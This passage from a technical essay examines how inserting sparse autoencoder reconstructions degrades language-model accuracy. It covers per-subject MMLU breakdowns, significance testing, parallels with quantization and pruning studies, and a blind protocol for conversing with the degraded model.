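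Its loss results give some guidance on where to insert the SAE. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse over the next few, and then gradually improved with depth. In GPT-2 small, the damage on short passages was greatest at the late layers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a layer that was safe in one model will be safe in another, and a benchmark score at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

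*Qwen-Scope* uses its SAEs to steer models, classify and generate data, improve further training and compare benchmarks, but has no section on accuracy with the reconstructions inserted. To compare benchmarks, the Qwen team recorded which latents were active on the last token of each question, and treated questions that activate the same latents as largely redundant. The original model processes the questions with no reconstruction inserted, so this comparison doesn't test how the reconstructions affect accuracy. If the SAE fails to represent something that arithmetic requires, this method won't detect the failure, because no latent represents the missing part.

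For mathematics, the closest thing to an insertion test is in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026). The paper studies R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. It replaces the changes that this training made to the feed-forward blocks with sparse adapters, then tests the resulting model on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

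The model with the adapters recovered a large part of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Its answers were also about as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. A control model had no adapters but shared everything with the reasoning model except the feed-forward blocks. It showed little sign of reasoning, so the adapters must have supplied most of the ability. This test is more demanding than picking a multiple-choice letter, because an error early in 13,000 tokens of working can make everything after it wrong. But it is more lenient than inserting an SAE, because the adapters only have to capture what the extra training changed, not everything the model computes. Adapters with more active latents did slightly better. The paper attributes the remaining gap mainly to differences in training data, because fine-tuning the feed-forward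 blocks directly left a similar gap.

*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using worked solutions in mathematics, science and code. It kept the error term during its interventions to avoid degrading the models. This suits the study of individual latents, but accuracy under such an intervention doesn't measure how much mathematical ability survives in the reconstruction. Programming benchmarks might reveal damage that doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores, because a program that is almost right usually fails its tests, but results for them seem even scarcer than those for mathematics.

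### Accuracy lost to steering

Benchmark scores collected while steering a model with an SAE are much easier to find. Some show large losses, but these often aren't evidence of insertion damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 of them active on each token, on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They then found a latent associated with refusals and clamped it, fixing its strength at a chosen value on every token. They tested the model on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems.

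| Strength of the refusal latent | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no SAE | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Clamped to 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Clamped to 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The score changes in the table come entirely from pushing the original activation along one direction, not from inserting the SAE. The baseline is the original model without the SAE, but the researchers added the error term back when they steered, so the reconstruction cancels out, as it does in most steering demonstrations. If x is the original activation, z the latent's normal strength, d its direction and c the clamped value, the later layers receive x + (c − z)·d. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped this latent and a second refusal latent to the lower value of 4, MMLU fell by only 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2.

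The steered model's benchmark answers contained no refusals, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. Amplifying a latent associated with philosophy did even more harm, so the damage isn't specific to refusal steering. Refusal steering also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent on MMLU and from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent on GSM8K.

On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 Mini chose the letter C far more often than any other. A strong preference for one letter lowers accuracy in every subject, even where the model's knowledge is intact. Anyone who finds a large drop after inserting a decomposition should therefore count how often the model picks each letter before concluding that knowledge has been lost.

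Some steering experiments leave out the error term, and then the two kinds of damage occur together. To separate them, a researcher needs a run with the SAE inserted and no latent changed:

| Run | Later layers receive | Cause of any drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| SAE inserted, no steering | x̂ | Insertion |
| Steering, error term kept | x + (c − z)·d | Steering |
| Steering, error term left out | x̂ + (c − z)·d | Both |

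Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on its own, 64 with the SAE inserted and 50 when the researcher also steers it without the error term. A paper that reported only the first and last scores would show a loss of 20 points, 6 of which come from inserting the SAE. The other 14 need not match the loss from steering with the error term kept, because steering may harm a model more when the insertion has already weakened it.

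Even without reconstruction, steering can drastically change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the chosen latent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* tested this kind of steering by adding single latent directions to the original activations of Qwen3-4B. The model refused 76 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one test set without steering, and about 1 per cent when steered with a randomly chosen latent. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model too impaired to produce the phrase would also have scored near zero.

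## Breaking the drop down by subject

A degraded model could drop five points on MMLU by losing about five points in each of the 57 subjects, or by losing twenty in a quarter of them and none in the rest. An even drop suggests general noise that makes every answer a little less reliable, while an uneven one suggests that the SAE leaves out something only some subjects need. If its dictionary had no latents for chemical structure, for example, accuracy should fall in chemistry but not in history.

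Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by subject for an SAE or a transcoder. Chen and colleagues give total scores for the Gemma models. *Line of Sight* compared token positions rather than subjects. It suggests that accuracy fell to near chance because the SAE had mostly seen image captions and simple instructions in training, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. If so, an SAE could also do badly in a subject because its training text contained little about it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checked replacement models built from transcoders on 50 prompts for each stage of its tasks, but it measured next-token agreement, which reached 98.7 per cent for the smallest model, rather than accuracy by subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used SAEs to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology. It found that inserting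 one into Gemma-2-2B raised the loss on general web text by 0.86 nats, which doesn't show whether biology suffered more than other subjects.

### What 100 questions can show

The test is easy to run, but many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. An accuracy of 70 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The difference between two such independent accuracies has a standard error of 6.5 points, which is larger than most of the drops a researcher would look for.

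Counting flips is more precise, as it is for a whole benchmark. Suppose that only the original model is right on 12 questions and only the degraded model is right on 6. Accuracy has dropped by 6 points. If the insertion did no net harm, each of the 18 flips would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 is then

p = 2 × [ C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6) ] / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

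where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 18 flips. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. The same rates of loss and gain over 3,000 questions leave no doubt:

| | 100 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original is right | 12 | 360 |
| Only the degraded model is right | 6 | 180 |
| Drop in accuracy | 6 points | 6 points |
| Standard error of the drop | 4.2 points | 0.8 points |
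| p | 0.24 | below 10⁻¹³ |

A researcher would need about 390 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Showing that a subject is undamaged is even harder. A p of 0.24 leaves the question open, because the test was too small to tell. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher declares in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then tests whether the true difference is smaller than that in both directions. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. On MMLU tasks, there were typically 14 per cent of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. At that rate, a test needs 2,164 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying that the difference is within 2 points, even if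 the true difference is zero. By the same formula, 100 questions can only certify that the difference is within about 9 points. Showing that an SAE leaves a model's medical knowledge intact will therefore take more questions than a single MMLU subject usually has.

In one of Singh's cases, a single MMLU subject with 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Accuracy stayed the same and the McNemar test gives p = 1, although the outcome changed on about a third of the questions. This is an extreme case from an early compressed model, and equal counts are more likely by chance in a small test. But across the whole collection, the typical share of questions that flipped was about five times the typical change in accuracy.

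### Comparing all 57 subjects

When each subject has few questions, the measured drops will vary between subjects even if the true drop is the same in all of them. If the true drop were 6 points in every subject and each measurement had a standard error of 4.2 points, the 57 measured changes would typically range from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 16. It would be easy to invent a reason why the subject with the largest loss depends on something the SAE has missed.

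Testing each subject separately makes this worse, because 57 tests at the 5 per cent threshold produce about three false alarms on average when nothing is damaged. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/57, or about 0.0009. In a subject with 18 flips, at least 17 would then have to be losses, a drop of 16 points or more. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/57, and accepts every result up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted results should then be false alarms. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, a study of what compression does to vocabulary, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) made 436 comparisons, of which 127 were significant before this correction and 95 after it.

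But a significant drop in chemistry doesn't show that the damage is specific to chemistry, because the model may have become worse at everything. The relevant comparison is between the drop in one subject and the drops elsewhere. A single test can cover all the subjects:

Q = Σ ( dᵢ − d̄ )² / SEᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the drop in subject i, SEᵢ is its standard error, and d̄ is the average drop, weighted toward subjects with smaller standard errors. If the damage is equal across subjects, Q should be around 56, one less than the number of subjects, and will exceed 74 only about 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who gets a Q of 60 has no good reason to interpret the ranking of subjects.

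Grouping the subjects makes smaller differences detectable. MMLU divides them into STEM, the humanities, the social sciences and a mixed group, each with roughly 3,000 questions or more. But averaging over a broad group can hide specific damage. If the SAE impairs arithmetic, accuracy may fall in physics, accounting and economics, which belong to three different groups. Sorting questions by what they require, such as calculation or recall of a name, would be more informative, provided the researcher does it before seeing the results.

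Subjects differ in question length as well as content. MMLU's history questions often include a long extract from a source, and its law questions often describe a case at length. An SAE trained on short texts could therefore do badly in history and law for the same reason that Bloom's early SAEs did badly on children's stories. Comparing long and short questions within a subject would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

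Dividing each drop by above-chance accuracy, as with the Gemma scores, can also change the ranking of subjects. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent is larger in points than one from 40 to 35, but it removes 15 per cent of the above-chance accuracy, against 33 per cent for the smaller fall. The adjustment is unreliable near chance. If the original model scores 30 per cent on 100 questions, the researcher is dividing by 5 points with a standard error of nearly 5. It is better to leave such subjects out or merge them with others.

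### What compression damages

People who compress models to make them cheaper to run have studied the same question for years. Pruning removes some of a model's weights, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Both produce an imperfect copy whose average score may not show what it has lost.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compares 30 image classifiers trained at each level of pruning with 30 unpruned ones, after subtracting each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class of image. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were on average much larger than the gains. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, 372 classes were affected, and with 50 per cent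 removed, 170 were. The significance threshold was 5 per cent for each class, so about 50 classes should pass by chance. That is far below 637 but close to the 58 classes affected by rounding weights to 16 bits, so the rounding result is only weak evidence of an uneven effect across classes.

Hooker and colleagues also looked at the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. The unpruned networks were right on only about 40 per cent of these images. In a study with 85 participants, 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes and 20 per cent had an incorrect or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of other images in each case. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore affected images that were already hard or ambiguous.

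The same seems to be true of language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers flipped. Gains nearly cancelled losses, even though a wrong answer can easily change to another wrong one. The paper's explanation is that wrong answers change more easily because the model's top two options are closer in probability. For Llama2-70B on MMLU, the gap between them averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model had been right 60 per cent of the time, and a third of the changed wrong answers had become right, it would have lost 3.0 points and gained 1.8.

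This makes any breakdown by subject harder to interpret. A subject in which the model often answers with low confidence will have more flips than one in which its confidence is usually high, even if the insertion disturbs both equally. Difficulty has a similar effect in mathematics. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) broke down the results of quantized Qwen2.5 models on the MATH benchmark by its subject and difficulty labels. The losses differed between subjects, but they also grew with difficulty, from almost nothing at the two easiest levels to, in some cases, 6 to 10 points or more at the hardest. Any comparison between algebra and geometry should therefore use questions of similar difficulty.

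Broader types of task differ as well. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized versions of models from five families on 11 benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B at 3 bits per weight, three methods of quantization preserved the following shares of above-chance performance:

| Method | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 60.2% | 33.5% | 24.1% |
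| GPTQ | 84.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |
| SPQR | 93.6% | 85.5% | 86.4% |

Most of the performance remained on all three types of task at 4 bits, and almost none remained at 2 bits. The differences among tasks were clearest between these two levels, so comparing tasks may also reveal little about what an SAE captures if the SAE does very little damage or a great deal.

Plain rounding also damages some abilities more than others, which weakens the inference that an uneven drop means the SAE's dictionary is missing content. Rounding applies the same rule to every weight and has no dictionary that could lack chemistry, yet it harmed performance on reasoning tasks much more than on common-sense tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how the same weight errors line up with the activations that different tasks produce. An uneven drop after inserting an SAE could have a similar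 cause.

Studies also disagree about what compression damages most. *UniComp* (2026) found that a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84 per cent of its performance on knowledge benchmarks but only 40 per cent on reasoning, while quantized models kept more than 97 per cent on knowledge. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that broad exam knowledge was fairly stable under quantization but less so under pruning. Zhou and colleagues found that 3-bit quantization damaged knowledge about as much as reasoning, perhaps because it was more severe than the quantization in the other studies. If SAEs resemble the milder methods, MMLU is a poor test of their worst damage, because it largely tests knowledge and lists the right answer among the options.

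A test can be more sensitive if the model has to produce the knowledge itself. Singh and colleagues asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and to use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions than before compression. Most still included the words in their sentences, though not always sensibly. One model had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song, but after compression it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Compression reduced performance more on rare words than on common ones in all eight small models for which the two were compared, and the difference was significant in six.

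In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in 11 ways and asked them about well-known and obscure people and things. The compressed models remained more accurate on the well-known ones but, at least under heavier compression, lost a larger share of their original accuracy on them than on the obscure ones. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier finding on rare words, since a rare word is different from an obscure fact and Singh and colleagues found larger models robust. Still, the two results are a reason not to predict which subjects an SAE will harm from how often those subjects appear in ordinary text.

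Measurements of a model's internals may not predict it either. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested nine models on 22 tasks. Tasks on which the pattern of attention-head activity changed more also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but this fell to 0.05 after they controlled for the model and the type of task. They learned more by restoring precision to one layer at a time and measuring how much accuracy returned. A comparable experiment with an SAE would add the error term back at only some tokens, such as the technical terms in chemistry questions, and count how many of the lost questions the model answers correctly again.

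Results from compressed models can suggest what to test for in an SAE, but they can't be assumed to carry over. Quantization usually changes weights throughout a model, and errors can grow from one layer to the next. An SAE leaves the weights alone, so the model can still retrieve facts stored in later layers if the reconstruction carries enough information. But if the SAE's dictionary has no direction for some concept, that concept may be missing every time a question depends on it, and rounding doesn't leave this kind of systematic gap. SAE damage could therefore be more selective than compression damage, though nobody has measured whether it is. A company may be pleased when a compressed model corrects some of the original's mistakes, but for a researcher who wants to explain the original model, each corrected mistake is another answer that the decomposition failed to reproduce.

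### Controls for a breakdown by subject

The easiest control is to run the original model twice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reran an uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to count how many answers changed. Small numerical differences between runs can change the model's answer when two options are almost tied, and these changes aren't evidence about the SAE.

A matched-noise control addresses the problem raised by plain rounding. For each token, the researcher replaces the activation x with

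x + |e| · u

where |e| is the length of the SAE's error term and u is a random direction of length one. Repeating the benchmark with, say, 20 sets of random directions shows how much each subject's accuracy varies under noise. If chemistry falls furthest under noise as well, it is probably just a fragile subject for this model. If it falls much further with the SAE than in any of the noise runs, while history does not, missing content becomes a more plausible explanation. Since SAE errors often do more harm than random errors of the same length, it is worth adding a second set of runs with the noise scaled up until the total drop is the same. Otherwise the SAE will look worse in every subject.

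Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, disturbed 19 open models in nine ways, including several kinds of quantization and pruning, as well as random noise in the weights. For a given model and text, the share of tokens whose most likely prediction changed depended almost entirely on the KL divergence, and all nine methods stayed within about 5.5 per cent of the same curve. Random noise is therefore a good guide to how many predictions ordinary compression will change, but it may not change the same ones, and Felicio did not test SAEs.

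Felicio's results also show that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing subjects. At the same divergence, fewer predictions changed on school mathematics problems than on ordinary prose, because a few tokens accounted for much of the divergence on the mathematics problems. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, nearly equaled the share of changed predictions on most texts.

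Another useful comparison is with an ordinary model that has the same loss as the degraded one, either a smaller model from the same family or an earlier checkpoint. If both have the same strengths and weaknesses by subject, the SAE has degraded the model in much the same way as reducing its size or training would. If the degraded model is much worse at chemistry than the ordinary one but better at history, the SAE has done a different kind of damage. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), a Pythia model with one feed-forward block replaced by a transcoder had about the same loss as a checkpoint trained on 25 per cent of the data. That model has only 160 million parameters, too few for a useful MMLU score, so comparing subjects this way needs a larger model with public checkpoints.

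We have good reason to expect models with similar loss to differ. Singh and colleagues describe two compressed models whose perplexity rose by 47.6 and 44.7 per cent, equivalent to loss increases of 0.39 and 0.37 nats. The first model lost 43.6 per cent of its correct definitions, while the second lost 3.6 per cent.

The last control is a second SAE, trained on the same activations with the same settings but a different random seed. If one SAE lowers accuracy in chemistry and the other in law, the pattern comes from chance in training rather than from what SAEs of this kind miss. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for benchmark accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran several benchmarks with five seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 3 per cent of the score, but it used the same SAE throughout, so these figures measure noise in the benchmarks,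 not variation between SAEs.

The researcher can also compare the two SAEs question by question. If each caused the model to lose 12 answers out of 100, and the losses were independent, only one or two questions would be lost under both. The overlap will probably be larger than that, because any disturbance can easily flip answers the model was unsure of. The overlap between an SAE and a matched-noise run shows how much to expect from this alone. The best place to start looking for missing content is the questions the model loses under both SAEs but rarely under noise.

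## Talking to the degraded model

A benchmark only finds faults in the abilities it tests. If inserting an SAE has made a model lose track of the user's name after a few paragraphs, a multiple-choice exam won't reveal it. Someone who talks to the model for an hour might well notice, which is the main appeal of the advice on Bushnaq's page to play with the degraded model. In conversation, the model also has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas a loss test gives it the correct preceding text for every prediction and a multiple-choice question ends after one letter.

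### How small errors compound

Suppose that at each token a degraded model has a chance q of writing something that derails its answer, such as a wrong number that the rest of a calculation uses. If q never changes and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of t tokens contains no such error is

(1 − q)ᵗ

With q at 1 per cent and t at 200, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, so only about 13 per cent of answers stay clean.

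| Chance of derailing at each token | Clean answers of 200 tokens | Clean answers of 4,000 tokens | Length at which half are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | practically none | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 98% | 67% | 6,931 tokens |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − q), a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies to tasks with many steps.

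The damage in the first row would barely show up in a loss test. If the SAE moves 1 per cent of the probability from acceptable tokens to a derailing one, the loss on human text rises by −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The smallest of the nine loss increases in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* was eight times that. Those models probably don't derail on 8 per cent of tokens, because much of the lost probability may go to harmless alternatives such as synonyms.

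Real models violate both assumptions behind the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and asked them to keep a running total as the user named one word per turn. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right when it answered without intermediate reasoning.

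The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, because of the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

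But reasoning may not always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 per cent. The new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect.

These models were all intact. If a degraded model behaves the same way, an SAE that causes a few extra errors also gives the model worse text to continue, and the gap between it and the original will widen as the answer gets longer. A researcher could check this by having each model finish answers that the other began. If the degraded model can correctly finish an answer that the original began, but not one that it began itself, most of the harm comes from reading its own errors. If the original can't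 finish the degraded model's answers correctly either, the early errors were serious enough to ruin the answer even for an intact model.

### A procedure for the conversations

There is no established protocol for talking to a degraded model. The following procedure combines ideas from the proposal with methods that researchers have used on related problems, and nobody seems to have tried it as a whole.

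The researcher first chooses whether to insert the SAE on the tokens of the prompt, the tokens of the reply, or both. Inserting it on both gives the full degraded model. With the SAE on the prompt only, the later layers receive a reconstructed question but an intact reply, so a failure suggests that the reconstruction has lost something about the question. With the SAE on the reply only, a failure suggests that the reconstruction lacks something the model needs for writing. The last token of the prompt belongs with the reply, because the model predicts the first token of its answer there.

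The SAE should be trained on activations from the same model that the researcher talks to. Some SAEs are trained on activations from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Inserting one of these into the chat version adds a mismatch that would make any SAE look worse.

Both models need the same instructions, maximum length and temperature. Temperature controls how often a model writes something other than its most probable token, and at zero it never does. A derailing token with a probability of 1 per cent would never appear at temperature zero, but would appear about once in 100 tokens at temperature one. Both zero and a normal setting are worth using, because zero makes it easy to find the first token at which the two replies differ, and a normal setting shows what a user would see. At a normal setting the researcher needs several replies to each prompt from each model,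 since two replies from the intact model will differ as well.

A script should then remove the labels and shuffle the transcripts, so that the reader doesn't know which model wrote which. The reader writes down the faults before seeing the labels. Some pairs should be two replies from the original model. If the reader finds as many faults in those pairs as in the others, the SAE probably isn't causing the faults.

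The prompts should cover abilities that could plausibly fail separately:

| Ability | What to try in conversation | Counted test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Ask about a minor historical figure, then ask for more detail | Correct answers to short factual questions |
| Multi-step reasoning | Ask for a worked solution, then for the reason behind one step | Correct final answers, and the position of the first wrong step |
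| Long contexts | Mention a detail early and return to it much later | Correct recall at several distances |
| Instructions | Ask for exactly four sentences, or for a list in a fixed format | Replies that pass an automatic check |
| Refusals | Mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar | Refusals of each kind of request |
| Other languages | Ask in French for an answer in English, then the reverse | Correct answers, and replies in the requested language |
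| Code | Ask for a short program, then for a change to it | Programs that pass their tests |

Refusals need their own row because an SAE can lack good latents for them, and few ordinary benchmarks would show it.

Conversations with the degraded model can only suggest faults, and the researcher has to test each one by counting failures on new prompts. Suppose the model seems to forget names. The researcher writes 200 prompts that contain a name and end with a request for it 100 tokens later, and 200 more with a gap of 2,000 tokens. A script checks each reply for the name. If the original model recalls 99 per cent of the names at both distances, but the degraded model recalls 97 per cent after 100 tokens and 70 per cent after 2,000, the fault is real and depends on distance. This test needs the same controls as a breakdown by subject, such as matched noise.

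### What degraded models have written

Published transcripts from degraded models are very hard to find, but a few papers describe or count what went wrong. *Line of Sight* reports the most dramatic failure, in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper's SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an L0 of only 5. Inserting an SAE at every token brought accuracy near chance on the three benchmarks (MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA) and left the model unable to give a coherent reply.

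The paper's explanation, that the benchmark questions were unlike the SAEs' training data, is plausible, but the very low L0 might also be a cause. Five latents may be enough to describe a patch of sky but too few for a word in the middle of an exam question. Asking the degraded model for simple captions would help decide between these explanations, because captions resemble the SAEs' training data.

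If the model had to write out its answers, the incoherence alone could explain the low accuracy. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters would show whether it still understood the pictures.

The small drop from inserting an SAE only at the image tokens also needs caution. In a separate experiment, the researchers set the activations at all image tokens to zero and scored how coherent the model's descriptions were. Zeroing them after layer 12 had a negligible effect, apparently because the model had already moved the information to the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs were at later layers, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens might have done little harm.

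*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* has the most careful count of broken text. Its replacement models wrote thousands of tokens per answer. The researchers slid a 200-token window along each answer and cut the answer off if copies of one sequence of one to five tokens filled more than a quarter of the window. A three-token phrase, for example, would have to appear at least 17 times. The table gives the share of answers they cut off.

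| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adapters, L0 of 10.3 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Adapters, L0 of 4.3 | 2.0% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Adapters, L0 of 1.4 | 2.4% | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.4 | 5.0% | 27.0% | 12.1% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 3.6% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| Control without adapters | 21.8% | 44.3% | 31.6% |

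Sparser adapters produced more repetition, but their benchmark accuracy differed much less, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed most of this damage. Fine-tuning the feed-forward blocks directly, without sparse adapters, still left 1.2 per cent of answers repetitive, so sparsity isn't the only cause.

The paper suggests that the repetition mostly occurs on hard questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Length could be another reason, because answers were more than three times as long on AIME25 as on MATH500. But length doesn't explain the whole difference if repetition is equally likely to start at every token. The adapters with an L0 of 1.4 fell into repetition on 2.4 per cent of MATH500 answers, so they would be expected to do so on about 7.6 per cent of AIME25 answers, and the actual figure was 17.7 per cent. The four sparsest sets of adapters all fell into repetition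 on AIME25 roughly twice as often as length alone predicts. This supports the paper's suggestion, but it could also happen if repetition becomes more likely as an answer goes on.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, attempted a more ambitious replacement. Its researchers wanted a second language model to read a plain-English description of each latent and work out from the text which latents should be active. They would then pass these simulated activations through the SAE's decoder and feed the output into the original model. If that worked, the descriptions would contain everything the SAE's encoder computes.

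EleutherAI tested the idea at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE that has about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active at a time. Using the better set of descriptions, the simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, identified 42 per cent of the active latents. It also correctly rejected about 90 per cent of the inactive ones, but the other 10 per cent come to about 13,000 latents, far more than the 50 that are really active. EleutherAI estimates that the simulator would have to reject about 99.9 per cent, which would still leave some 130 latents wrongly marked as active. The simulator was also poor at predicting how strongly a latent was active, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.2. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder in this way almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

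The researchers also tried an easier version in which the simulator only had to identify the active latents. They supplied the true strengths and left out the false positives. The simulator often did reasonably well, because the latents it found tended to be the strongest. When it missed some of the strongest ones, however, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats, which typically means that the tokens the original model favoured became more than 20,000 times less probable.

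EleutherAI concludes that identifying under half of the active latents can be enough for "coherent" text (the quotation marks are EleutherAI's). The post includes no samples, and its figures come from next-token predictions rather than from text the model wrote. It reports the median divergence because the spread was so wide, but a median barely reflects occasional huge errors, and one such error can spoil the rest of a reply. EleutherAI leaves benchmark tests to future work, so the claim of coherence is largely unchecked.

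Image generators make a useful comparison because an SAE's effect on a picture is easy to see. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) inserted an SAE with 5,120 latents, 10 of them active, into one block of the image generator SDXL Turbo and compared pictures for 100 captions. The changes were minor, but the researchers still kept the original activations in their later experiments to prevent reconstruction errors from affecting the results. The generator also produced each picture in a single step, so it did not build on its own flawed output as a language model does.

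### When a model can read French but not write it

A degraded model may still understand something that it can no longer produce. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* shows this in Gemma 3, a more recent family of Google models. Ablating a single French latent suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance intact. The paper concludes that such interventions affect what a model writes more than what it knows. This was a deliberate ablation of one latent, so it isn't evidence that inserting an SAE has the same effect. But it does show that a model can pass MMLU and a comprehension test despite a fault that anyone would notice immediately after asking it to reply in French.

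A rise in loss would show that the model has a fault, but not which one. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppressed the two latents most specific to a language and found that loss rose far more on text in that language than on other text. The paper interprets this as the model losing a capability specific to that language. But loss on French text would also rise if the model still understood French and had only become less likely to write it, because loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. Asking the model a question in French and requesting the answer in English distinguishes these cases.

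The choice of output language seems to depend on very few directions. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) switched the output of two Gemma models from English to another language, with up to 90 per cent success, by changing one latent at one layer. An SAE that reconstructed such a direction too weakly might therefore make a model answer in the wrong language while doing little other harm, though nobody seems to have looked for this.

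The French result also doesn't show where the surviving comprehension is stored. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that an intervention on latents can't change whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The paper uses 1 − |e|/|x|, where e is the error term and x the activation, as a limit on what such an analysis can establish. For the toy activation with a squared error of about 10 per cent, the limit is only 0.69. If the French experiment kept the error term, some of the comprehension may have depended on it. To find out whether the latents are enough for the model to understand French, we would have to insert the reconstruction and leave out the error term.

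### How far to trust impressions

A few good conversations are weak evidence that a degraded model is reliable. If the model fails in 5 per cent of conversations, a researcher has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 20 of them. After 20 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Someone who expects damage will also find it, because intact models make mistakes too. The story in which Caleb eats an onion and then turns up a second time came from an intact model, but a reader who believed an SAE was in place would probably have blamed it. One way to check is to have the reader guess which transcript in each of 20 pairs came from the degraded model. Someone who can't tell the difference will get 12 or more right 25 per cent of the time, but 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so 15 correct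 guesses, unlike 12, are decent evidence of a visible difference.

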